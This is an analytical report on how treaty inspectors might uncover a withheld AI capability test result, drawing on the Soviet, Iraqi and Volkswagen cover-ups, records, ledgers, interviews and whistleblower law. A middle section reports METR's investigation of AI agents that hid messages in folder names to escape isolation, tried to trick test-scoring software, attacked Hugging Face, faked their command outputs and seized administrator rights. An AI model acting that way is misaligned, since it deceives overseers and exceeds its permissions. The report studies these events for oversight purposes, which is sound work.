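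On August 18, 2015, Volkswagen supervisors approved a script that continued the deception for a meeting with the California regulator. The next day, an employee ignored their instructions and told the regulator that some cars treated emissions differently on test rollers than on the road. Volkswagen formally admitted the cheating on September 3. The supervisor who made the admission falsely implied that he had only just found out.

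In late August, a Volkswagen lawyer told engineers that they would soon have to preserve their documents and should check what they had. Several understood this as advice to delete the documents first. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted thousands of documents, and at least two asked an engineering firm that Volkswagen half owned to do the same. Volkswagen later recovered many of the files, so investigators could read some of the engineers' objections from 2006, but only after the company had stopped lying.

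Even then, Volkswagen did not admit everything at once. On November 2, US regulators accused it of cheating with its larger diesel engines as well. Volkswagen denied this, but Audi's representatives admitted it about two weeks later.

### Testimony, measurement and documents compared

| | Soviet Union | Iraq | Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First outside evidence | Anthrax epidemic, 1979 | Unexplained growth media, by April 1995 | Road tests, known to the company by March 2014 |
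| Who spoke | Institute director, then another senior scientist | Government officials, then a general | Employee whose rank the plea agreement does not give |
| Delay before the first important disclosure | 14 years from the start of the ban | About 4 years from the start of inspections | About 9 years from the design of the software |
| Main use of documents | Recorded the cover-up, but reached the public about 20 years later | Helped inspectors check new admissions | Recorded who knew, despite deletions |

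In Iraq and at Volkswagen, measurements showed that the official story was false before people explained why. In the Soviet case, outsiders had only suspicions until Pasechnik told them the scale of the programme. The three cases suggest that inspectors should not wait for someone to come forward. Volkswagen's engineers raised objections with their managers in 2006, but the plea agreement records no disclosure to regulators until 2015, when the regulators already had the road test results and were pressing for an answer.

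High rank did not always make someone a better witness. Pasechnik had run an institute and could describe both its science and its place in the wider programme. Kamel had far more power but was vague about biology. Volkswagen's junior engineers understood the software better than most executives could have. In a case like Heron's, inspectors would want to hear from both an evaluator who remembered how she had obtained the score of 61 and an executive who knew why the company had declared 22.

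A witness also did not guarantee a confession. Iraq and Volkswagen admitted more when they had something immediate to gain or lose, such as relief from sanctions or permission to sell cars. The Soviet Union faced a diplomatic protest but kept lying. Three cases cannot prove that pressure caused the admissions, but they are a reason to include a penalty in an AI treaty for leaving inspectors' questions unanswered.

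### What carries over to a withheld AI test result

AI companies could use cover stories much like the Soviet and Iraqi ones. Claims to be making vaccines and animal feed were plausible because much of the equipment has both peaceful and military uses. Many of the staff on a run like Osprey might believe they were building a coding assistant.

Volkswagen's method would also work for AI, since a developer could recognise inspectors and mislead them, as Baker and colleagues warn. Somebody would have to write and maintain the program that did this, and those people would be witnesses like the ones at Volkswagen.

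Inspectors should also expect a first admission to be incomplete. Iraq admitted making biological agents but denied putting them in weapons, and Volkswagen admitted cheating with one engine while denying it for another. If Heron's developer withdrew the score of 22 and declared the 35 from May, inspectors would still have good reason to ask about later tests.

The largest difference is that a test result has no physical supply chain. Iraq needed tonnes of growth media, and foreign companies had records of selling it. Heron's evaluators could produce the 61 with chips the company already owned, so inspectors would have no equivalent of the missing 17 tonnes and would have to look for gaps in the company's own records.

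Independent researchers could also test Volkswagen's cars because they were on public sale, unlike an internally deployed model. The cars remained available for further tests, whereas a developer could delete the checkpoint that had scored 61.

Some of the earlier discrepancies were too large to explain away for long, such as a stock of growth media that would have lasted a hospital system 195 years. Heron's developer would find the gap between scores of 22 and 61 easier to defend, because it could call the lower score an honest result of an ordinary test.

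AI employees might also be slower to recognise a violation, because an evaluator who records a high score has done nothing wrong and may never see the declaration that leaves it out. By contrast, someone who fills a bomb with anthrax knows the work is banned, and Volkswagen's engineer knew his colleagues were planning to cheat.

The delays in these cases would be far too long for AI. Iraq took four years to admit its programme. At its recent pace, the best score on Epoch AI's index would rise by 56 points in that time, which is twice the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If a witness took that long to come forward, the company might already have replaced Heron several times.

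## What traces would a withheld result leave in internal documents?

Inspectors who searched the company's files for Heron's score of 61 would probably find plenty of evidence. A large test takes chips, software and several people's time, and staff keep records of all three for ordinary reasons such as budgeting, fixing faults and informing colleagues. To withhold the result safely, the company would have to make these records agree with a false declaration.

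### From the test to the declaration

Suppose a treaty requires developers to declare the highest score they have recorded on a test of how well a model can break into computer systems. If a model scores above 50, the developer must stop using it until inspectors have examined it. The records below are invented, and a real company's would differ in detail.

On June 9, an evaluator requests 64 chips and starts the test on Heron's final checkpoint. The cluster's scheduling software, which assigns jobs to chips, logs her name, the start and end times, and the checkpoint's name and fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The job runs for 40 hours and uses 2,560 chip-hours. That is less than 1% of the 336,000 chip-hours a 2,000-chip cluster provides in a week, so an inspector with only a power meter would probably miss it. The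 job log contains the exact figures, though they take up only one line among thousands.

The test software saves transcripts of what Heron does. On June 11 it calculates the score of 61 and adds it to a dashboard, next to the scores of 22 from March and 35 from May. The evaluator posts the new score in a chat thread, where a colleague asks whether the model cheated. The evaluator checks the transcripts, finds no cheating, and on June 15 finishes a draft report that places Heron above the treaty threshold.

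The cybersecurity lead passes the draft to the head of safety, who discusses it with two executives. On June 22, one of them writes a threshold memo, which compares the result with the treaty's limit and recommends what to do. He argues that the June test used unusually strong tools and does not reflect how customers will use Heron. The executives decide to declare the 22. The final report of June 24 covers only the tests from March and May. That week, the company cuts the number of people who can open the test folder from 40 to seven and moves Heron's weights to more secure storage. It sends inspectors the declaration on June 30.

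| Record | What it could prove | Who can usually read it | What inspectors would compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and compute logs | Someone ran a long job on a particular checkpoint | Infrastructure staff, often other engineers | The list of reported tests; budgets for chip use |
| Checkpoint names and fingerprints | Which version of Heron the evaluators tested | Training and evaluation staff | The version in use and the version in the declaration |
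| Test transcripts | What Heron did, and whether it cheated | Evaluators and test engineers | A separate log that the model could not reach; a repeat of the test |
| Score dashboard | The score existed by June 11 | Everyone on the project, unless the company restricts it | The transcripts behind the score; the final report |
| Chat threads | Who heard about the score, and when | Members of the channel | The dashboard; what those people say in interviews |
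| Draft and final reports | What the evaluators concluded, and what changed | Evaluators and the managers who review their work | Each other, with the history of edits |
| Threshold memo | Executives knew the score and had a reason for not declaring it | A few managers, perhaps lawyers | The treaty's wording; memos about other models |
| Access lists | Who could have seen the result | Security staff and administrators | Earlier versions; lists for similar projects |
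| Security upgrades | The company began to guard Heron more closely | Security and infrastructure staff | The declared score; the company's safety policy |

A chat thread may be the earliest record of a new ability, because people tell their colleagues about a surprise before they write a report. In his essay for OpenAI, Pachocki writes that the company had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions to questions that he and others had long thought about appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. An inspector who read that thread could tell roughly when staff noticed the new ability and who discussed it, but would still need the proofs, and mathematicians' checks of them, to know whether the solutions were correct.

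### Why mismatches can be better evidence than a memo

The June 22 memo looks like the strongest evidence against Heron's developer, but the company could dispute it. Its executives might call it one manager's opinion, or claim they later found a fault in the test. Inspectors might also never find the memo, since only a few people would have a copy.

Mismatches between ordinary records are harder to avoid, because the records are produced by different people and programs for different purposes. The engineer who maintains the job log, for example, wants to know who is using the chips and has no reason to think about the treaty. In Heron's case, inspectors could find a 40-hour hacking test with no reported score, a draft report with a section missing from the final version, and much tighter security than a customer-service model with a score of 22 would seem to need. Even the shortened final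 report would contain the score of 35 from May, which is higher than the declared score.

Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Long jobs crash, and evaluators drop results when they discover mistakes. Companies also tighten security for reasons unrelated to test scores. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped all work with the family of research models mainly responsible and locked down their weights, according to its technical report on the incident. An outsider who knew only about the lockdown could not have told whether the company was worried about the models' behaviour, their abilities or theft.

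Several mismatches together are more persuasive. Suppose that at honest companies, one draft in five loses a score before the final version, one long test in ten has no reported result, and one model in ten gets tighter security than its declared scores would suggest. If these events were unrelated, all three would coincide in only one case in 500:

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002

In practice, the missing score and the shortened report would be partly related, because a faulty test would explain both. Inspectors could check that explanation, since evaluators who found a fault would normally describe it somewhere, repair the software and run the test again. If inspectors found neither a description of a fault nor a second run, they would have good reason to doubt the company.

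The company restricted the folder within days of the threshold memo, so inspectors would want to know who requested the change and what reason they gave. If the company had restricted it in April, the restriction would be weak evidence about the June test.

### METR's reconstruction of the Hugging Face attack

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave outsiders unusual access to its internal records. It invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to its offices for a total of six days to study how its agents had come to attack Hugging Face. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes what they found and how far they could trust the evidence.

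The agents were taking a hacking test that included some impossible tasks. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, but they found they could leave messages in an internal store of software packages by writing them as folder names. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. They were mostly looking for ways to trick the software that scored the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

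OpenAI gave the investigators 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. The investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers and analysed the material using about $400,000 worth of free access to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR took no payment. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, agreed the questions with them in advance, and could remove any nonpublic information from the published report.

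At first, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. METR checked them for completeness against the message board. It took 100 random messages, of which 15 concerned Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to agents in the transcripts. A larger check by OpenAI suggested that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for any transcript from the test that mentioned the board, and provided about 1,200. METR believes it traced 99 of another 100 messages to agents in the enlarged set.

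Inspectors could use the same method to compare Heron's job log with the tests the company reported, but they would need to match the complete lists, because a sample would probably miss a single missing score. If a developer ran 5,000 test jobs in a year and left one out of its list, a random check of 100 would have only a 2% chance of including it. Software could match the complete lists quickly if both used the same job numbers.

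Even with good access, METR could not determine whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. The agents had learned to fake the output of their own commands, and METR found at least 96 cases, in about 7% of the transcripts. All were small and easy to recognise once found, but an earlier search for deception had missed them. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. METR thinks they are unlikely to have changed the board in any important way, but cannot rule it out.

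The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions. METR estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the date and time. In tests, the median error was about 12 seconds and the largest about nine hours. An error of a few hours could matter in a treaty case, for example if inspectors needed to know whether a score existed before an executive signed the declaration.

The agreed scope excluded some questions, including how well OpenAI had responded, but OpenAI's own report covers part of that history. On June 27, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity, which they traced to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. In early July, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not realise that the message board existed or that it mattered.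 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signals that the company missed or did not act on. Inspectors who found a similar alert about Heron could prove that someone at the company had the information, but not that the executives did.

METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It acknowledges that some of its drafting and redaction decisions were affected by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report argued that the law should require companies to accept investigations of serious incidents, with access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Treaty inspectors would need something closer to this, because a company withholding a result would be unlikely to invite them back for more data.

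### What the law already makes developers keep

Inspectors can compare records only if the records still exist. California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws for the largest AI developers, but these laws would protect few of Heron's records.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers must publish reports summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They may remove trade secrets and security details but must keep the unredacted information for five years, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California requires identical reports, and Illinois has the same five-year rule, according to the law firm's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. New York also requires developers to send a state agency summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal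 use, normally every three months, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

The five-year rule preserves what a developer removes from a published document. Heron's score of 61 never appeared in one, and the rule would not obviously cover a job log, a chat thread or an early draft. The version of the RAISE Act signed in December 2025 went further, requiring developers to record specific tests and results in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, according to the National Law Review. But lawmakers later replaced much of that version with text similar to California's, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports, so inspectors could not assume the requirement had survived.

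Only Illinois will require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An auditor might notice that a long test has no score, but her job would be to check whether the developer complied with the Illinois law, which does not contain the treaty's threshold.

### Proposals for more reliable records

Scher suggests several ways for inspectors to obtain records they could trust. He proposes them for detecting banned AI research, but inspectors could also use them to look for a withheld result.

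The simplest measure is to require developers to keep an auditable record of important activities, including meeting notes, code changes and computing jobs, and to hand over selected parts on request. Scher expects companies to find this more acceptable than having auditors in their offices, but considers it weaker evidence. He places it tenth in an informal ranking of 12 measures for declared organisations. Inspectors would have to know what to ask for. If they requested every final report on Heron's hacking abilities, they would receive one that omitted the June test, but if they asked for the June job log, they would find the unexplained job and could then request its transcripts, its score and any drafts that mentioned it.

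A company could also alter a record before handing it over. Scher mentions a cryptographically signed ledger of a developer's software code as a possible safeguard, and a treaty could extend the idea to test results. In one common design, each entry's fingerprint depends on the entry before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here recordₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint, and H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. The developer signs the latest fingerprint with a secret digital key and sends it to inspectors every day. The fingerprint does not reveal the records' contents. If someone later changed Heron's score from 61 to 16, that entry's fingerprint and all later ones would change and no longer match the inspectors' copies.

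The ledger would not protect against entries that were false from the start or never made. Inspectors would therefore have to compare the number and size of the jobs in the ledger with independent measurements of chip use. But as the power-meter example shows, a test as small as Heron's could fall within the margin of error of those measurements.

Scher ranks AI-assisted review first among the measures for declared organisations. An AI system would read a developer's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. It might report that a 40-hour hacking test had no matching score, without revealing how the test worked. Scher identifies two difficulties: inspectors must be able to confirm that the right review takes place every time, and the AI must be competent, hard to trick and not secretly working against the inspectors. METR encountered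 the second difficulty when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts of the attack, in which the same model ran about 5% of the agents. The model overlooked data and tended to accept the attacking agents' view of events, and METR could not be sure that it had never lied.

If a developer refused to cooperate, inspectors could seek an international search warrant for its offices, files and computers. Scher argues that researchers benefit from writing down their ideas and experiments, so a search would often find written records. He suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each warrant. That would guard against governments that protected their own companies and foreign inspectors who overreached.

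A search would also need to happen quickly, because a warning would give the company time to prepare. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can demand an inspection of any site in another member state at short notice, and the other state may not refuse. No state has used this right, so there is little evidence of how a government would respond. A judge would want grounds for a search, and an unexplained test in the job log might be enough even if a general suspicion was not.

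### What inspectors might still miss

The executives might agree, in a conversation that nobody wrote down, to declare the 22 and withhold the 61. Inspectors would then have no threshold memo, but the job log, transcripts and dashboard would still show that the 61 existed before the declaration. Inspectors could use those records to establish that the company withheld the result, even without knowing who made the decision.

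Legal privilege could keep some records from inspectors. It generally protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of getting legal advice, but not the underlying facts. A company could probably not make the score of 61 privileged just by sending it to a lawyer. It might be able to withhold the lawyer's advice on whether the treaty required it to report the score, which could be the best evidence of what the executives believed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's outside experts, including the security company CrowdStrike, were assisting its lawyers, an arrangement that can help a company claim privilege over some of the experts' work. A treaty would have to specify which records inspectors could see despite such a claim.

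Companies also delete data for ordinary reasons. On July 6, two days before the agents in METR's study began using their message board, OpenAI replaced the package store with a fresh copy. According to METR, OpenAI confirmed that this erased the messages on an earlier board. OpenAI's report describes taking the old system offline the day before the replacement and preserving its storage. Both accounts could be true if the old files survived elsewhere, and an inspector would want to ask whether they did. In Heron's case, the inspector would also need to know how long the company normally kept its chats. One missing thread would mean little if every thread disappeared after 90 days, but it would be a mismatch if only the thread about the June test had gone.

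Forged records are harder to detect when the forger controls everything inspectors can compare them with. Iraq's "recreated" documents failed to deceive inspectors partly because foreign suppliers had their own records. Few outsiders might hold such records about an AI company, but inspectors could check its account against a cloud provider's bills or an outside tester's copy of a score. A job's name is weak evidence of what it did, so inspectors should also ask for the code it ran.

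Trade secrets limit what inspectors could show others. METR included more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning in its private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI allowed it to publish only 30 verbatim. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained and used the research model. If a treaty allowed inspectors to read such material but not publish it, other governments would have to trust the inspectors' conclusions without seeing all the evidence.

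Finally, there may be too much for people to read. Many of METR's transcripts ran to several million tokens each. If the average were only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours for each transcript and more than 30 years of full-time work for all 1,300. METR's AI agents went through them in days, but produced over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators did not have time to read much of what three of their 12 main searches had found. If inspectors looking for Heron's missing score already had the job number, they could start with the transcripts from that one test.

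## How could inspectors learn the truth from these employees?

An employee who knew about Heron's score of 61 could save inspectors a long search by telling them which test to ask about. She would have to be willing to speak and have a way to do it without losing her job. The inspectors would then have to decide whether to believe her.

### Employees who have already spoken

Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman reported the exchange for the New York Times in September 2026, in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security*. According to the longer version of their story in DT Next, executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the company could release the models on time.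 The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes such reports seriously and has internal channels for them.

These employees were willing to put a concern in writing and, later, to talk to reporters anonymously. But the public learned of their warning only after the attack. If they could have approached an inspector when they wrote it, someone outside the company might have known about the problem months earlier. Their warning was about how OpenAI ran its tests, which is less secret than a test result.

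In November 2026, more than two dozen people described something close to a withheld result when they told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said the unreleased models were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

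If a treaty declaration had left those models out, the article would have given inspectors a good reason to ask about them, but it would not have identified which checkpoint to test or what score to look for. The sources were also discussing something many of their colleagues were already arguing about, so they took less risk than someone would by revealing a score known to seven people.

Other employees have spoken under their own names. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote on X that AI could kill everyone within a decade, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). This was a forecast, so inspectors could not compare it with a declaration.

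All these people worked for private companies, whereas an engineer in a secret state programme might risk prison. Baker and colleagues consider that a government might block or alter a whistleblower's messages. They point out that encrypted connections and anonymity tools such as Tor are not designed to protect someone who is under video surveillance or whose computer is already compromised. A negotiator can therefore learn little from the American cases about how many people would speak in a state programme.

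### What an employee could lose

Employees of AI companies can have a lot of money at stake. In 2024, the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). An employee who keeps her equity could still lose money by exposing a false declaration, and so could her colleagues, because the company's shares might fall if inspectors stopped it from using its best model.

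Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that broad agreements prevented them from voicing their concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help, because those laws protect people who report violations and the risks they feared were not yet illegal. A treaty could partly solve this by making false declarations a violation and cancelling any agreement that stopped staff from reporting them to inspectors.

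Some employees would stay silent out of loyalty. An evaluator might like her colleagues, believe in the company's aims, or think a less careful rival would benefit if she spoke.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Other employees who could not tell which account was right might still decide it was safer to say nothing.

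### Which employees the law protects

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has special protections for whistleblowers at the largest AI developers. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone.

An evaluator who tests whether Heron can break into computer systems would very probably qualify, because assessing that kind of risk is her job. A red-team contractor does similar work but might not qualify, because the definition covers employees. A pretraining lead is an employee, but her job is to make the model stronger. Unless the company had also given her some responsibility for safety, she might fall outside the definition even if she knew that Heron's loss was far lower than the declaration implied.

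Even the evaluator would have only partial protection. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company who have authority over her or the power to investigate, but it does not mention treaty inspectors. She must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger or that it has broken SB 53, and a false treaty declaration might not meet either condition. California's general whistleblower law protects a wider range of employees who report illegal conduct to the government, so it could help the pretraining lead if American law made the false declaration illegal.

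The European Union's protection depends less on a person's duties. Its AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former staff as well as employees. If someone shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, her employer must prove that it acted for another reason. That rule would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's safety executive. But the directive protects reports about breaches of EU law, so it would cover a report of a false treaty declaration only if EU law also required the declaration to be accurate. It might also do little for an evaluator who worked in San Francisco.

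Congress has not yet passed a comparable federal law. The Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, sponsored by three Republicans and three Democrats, would bar companies from retaliating against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. According to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. Violations would include breaches of federal AI law and a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety. People would have six years to file a claim, but the bill offers whistleblowers no rewards.

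| | Evaluator | Red-team contractor | Pretraining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Very probably covered | Probably not covered | Doubtful |
| EU directive, for breaches of the AI Act | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if passed | Covered | Covered | Covered |

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block, but it was still pending on November 5. His office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites a joint letter from 22 groups as a sign of growing support. If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, senators will have to introduce it again. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities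 in both chambers in November and appear eager to investigate technology companies. That could help a new version of the bill, though it does not guarantee a vote.

Congress could also change the legal protections for evaluators in California. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a proposed federal package that would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If it passed, evaluators in California would need to know whether the federal version kept SB 53's protections.

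A treaty could fill some of these gaps. Starting from the 2025 draft treaty, Scher proposes secure and anonymous reporting channels, financial rewards, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Asylum would matter most to someone whose own government had ordered the violation. He also suggests that inspectors teach researchers the rules and how to report a breach. World leaders could declare publicly that taking part in a violation is a serious offence even if a superior orders it. In 1973, the director of the CIA gave a similar instruction, ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter.

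### A visit to the verifier's building

Legal protection would be of little use to an evaluator who could not reach an inspector without her employer noticing. Baker and colleagues propose regular visits to solve this problem. For Heron's developer, the procedure might work like this:

1. The company gives the verifier a list of the staff who work on its declared activities. The verifier checks the list against published papers and social media, asks questions to find out whether people know what their jobs require, and considers whether the number of staff is normal.
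2. The company sends these people at regular intervals to a building near its offices that the verifier physically secures. Because they all go, nobody attracts suspicion by going.
3. Every visit lasts the same time, whether or not the employee has anything to report.
4. The employee reads the declarations about her own work on a computer in the building. A representative of the company and an inspector supervise her, but neither can see the screen or the keyboard. The inspector checks the file's fingerprint to confirm that it matches the declaration the company submitted.
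5. The employee tells an inspector privately if something is wrong. She may describe the suspected violation and say where to look, but she may not hand over the company's models, data or code.

The equal length of the visits matters because a company could otherwise identify a whistleblower by how long each person stayed. If 286 people stayed for 20 minutes and one stayed for two hours, the company would know whom to suspect. At 20 minutes each, 287 visits would take about 96 hours, or 12 eight-hour days in one room. But an evaluator with a complicated story might have to finish it at her next visit, which could be months later. Hour-long visits would give her more time but occupy the room for about 36 days.

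An employee who did not know there was anything to report could become a witness by reading the declaration. If the evaluator who ran Heron's June test saw that the declared results ended in May, she would know the executives had not declared the 61.

The value of a visit would depend on which parts of the declaration each person read. If the company showed the evaluator only the March score of 22, she could truthfully confirm it. Inspectors should choose the passages themselves and show evaluators the complete list of declared results, because evaluators can't tell whether a result is missing unless they see the whole list.

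Even if the visits hid which employee had talked, inspectors could expose that person by acting on what they had learned. Only seven people in the example know about the 61. If inspectors asked the company about a June 9 hacking test, the executives would have seven suspects, and probably fewer if they knew who had objected to the declaration. Inspectors could protect their source by requesting the job logs for every test that month and waiting until they could plausibly have found the discrepancy themselves, but the company would still be using Heron in the meantime.

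The company would need protection too, since inspectors might use the visits to collect trade secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest that the parties agree in advance on what inspectors may ask, so that the company can later check with its employees whether the inspectors pressed them for more. But a manager who is allowed to ask an employee what the inspectors wanted to know could easily go on to ask what she told them. A treaty should therefore let the company ask how the inspectors behaved, but forbid it from asking what the employee said.

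The procedure also becomes impractical for very large organisations. Amazon's cloud business and the chipmaker TSMC each have around 100,000 employees, so Baker and colleagues would limit visits mainly to the most relevant staff. A small, loyal group could still defeat the system by lying.

### Interviews

Inspectors could learn something by interviewing employees who did not intend to report a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives its inspectors the right to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Baker and colleagues think employees could agree on a false story but might struggle to tell it convincingly.

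Open questions would make it harder for employees to hide a result. If an inspector asked an evaluator whether Heron had scored 22, she could simply say yes. If he asked her to describe her work in June, she would have to leave out a week of testing or invent something to fill it. He could then ask an infrastructure engineer what had run on the cluster that week, and the engineer might mention the 40-hour test without realising that it mattered. Inspectors should also avoid supplying the answer themselves, as UNSCOM's chairman did with Hussein Kamel.

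Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct by inspectors. This would reassure a researcher who feared foreign officials, but it could silence one who feared her own government. The second researcher could speak more freely in private, so inspectors would probably need both supervised and private interviews.

Inspectors could not rely on lie detectors alone. The CIA and the National Security Agency require all personnel to take polygraph tests, but Scher notes that scientists have not established that polygraphs are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 287 people, ten of whom were lying, with a device that caught 80% of liars and wrongly flagged 10% of honest people. It would flag eight liars and about 28 honest employees. Scher would still sponsor research into better methods, since even a weak signal could show inspectors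 where to look further. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing the technology, because governments could abuse it.

### How many people to interview

Inspectors may not have time to interview everybody. Suppose that they choose m people at random from a staff of N, and that k of the staff know about a withheld result. The chance that they meet at least one person who knows is:

P = 1 − C(N−k, m) ÷ C(N, m)

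If inspectors choose m people at random from a staff of N, k of whom know, there are C(N, m) possible groups, and C(N−k, m) of them contain nobody who knows. The chance that inspectors miss everyone who knows is therefore C(N−k, m) / C(N, m), and the chance that they choose at least one person who knows is 1 − C(N−k, m) / C(N, m).

GPT-4's list of 287 contributors gives a realistic size for the staff. If ten of them know about the result and inspectors interview 40:

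P = 1 − C(277, 40) ÷ C(287, 40) ≈ 0.78

The inspectors have a 78% chance of meeting somebody who knows about the concealed result, although they interview only about one person in seven. If only three people know, the chance falls to 36%.

Inspectors may interview someone who knows about the concealed result and still learn nothing from her. Suppose each person who knows has a 10% chance of disclosing the result in an interview, independently of the others. The 40 interviews would include 1.4 such people on average, and the chance that at least one of them disclosed the result would be only about 13%.

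Inspectors could improve their chances by choosing whom to interview. For example, if all ten people who know are in a group of 60 evaluators, post-training staff and managers, inspectors could choose their 40 interviewees from that group.

| Interview plan | Chance of meeting someone who knows | Chance of disclosure, if each has a 10% chance | Chance of disclosure, if each has a 30% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
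| 40 people from the whole staff of 287 | 78% | 13% | 35% |
| 40 people from the 60 in relevant jobs | Over 99.9% | 50% | 90% |
| All 287 people | 100% | 65% | 97% |

At the lower rate of disclosure, inspectors who understood the company's jobs would be almost four times as likely to learn about the result with the same number of interviews. Even if they interviewed everyone, they would have a 35% chance of hearing nothing about it. At that point, they could gain more by using legal protection, rewards and privacy to make people more willing to talk than by holding more interviews.

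The 10% and 30% figures are assumptions, and no study has measured how often AI employees would disclose a withheld result to inspectors. As with the leak formula, the answer would change if people did not decide independently, for example if a company lawyer had told all ten to say the same thing. Inspectors who chose only from the 60 relevant people would miss an engineer in another department who had heard about the result by accident, so they might reserve a few interviews for a random sample of other employees.

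### Signed statements and resident evaluators

Scher proposes that developers periodically submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each attesting that the company is not doing or planning banned research. He models this on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an American law that requires chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify their companies' financial reports and makes false certification a crime.

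For a withheld result, the statements could be more specific. An evaluator might sign a statement that she knows of no score for Heron higher than the one declared. Once she signed, she could no longer tell herself that the declaration was somebody else's responsibility, and she would risk punishment if she had lied. If she refused to sign, inspectors would have a reason to talk to her.

The choice of signatories would matter as much as the wording. If the company chose five people who had never heard of the June test, all five could sign honestly. Random selection would not help much, because five people chosen from 287 would have only a 16% chance of including any of the ten who knew. A treaty could instead name the jobs whose holders must sign, such as the head of each evaluation team, the post-training lead and the person who maintains the test software. Scher considers attestations cheap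 but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would probably work best at an ordinary company where several people were uneasy about a false declaration and nobody had yet asked them to sign it.

A resident inspector could see some results directly. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher suggests similar auditors for AI developers and, in his informal ranking of measures for declared organisations, ranks them second, after AI-assisted code review.

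Anthropic and OpenAI have promised a voluntary form of inspection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, WLRN reported. He also committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Unlike treaty inspectors, these evaluators would be there at the company's invitation, so the company can decide what they see and can end the arrangement.

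An embedded evaluator who could open Heron's score dashboard would have seen the 61 on June 11, before any executive had decided what to declare, and without having to persuade anybody to talk. The company could avoid this by running its most sensitive tests in a folder or building she could not access. Staff might help her notice, for example by mentioning a meeting she had not been invited to. Her usefulness would depend on whether she could choose which meetings to attend and which files to open, and could report to the verifier without the company's approval, freedoms that METR's investigators did not have at OpenAI.

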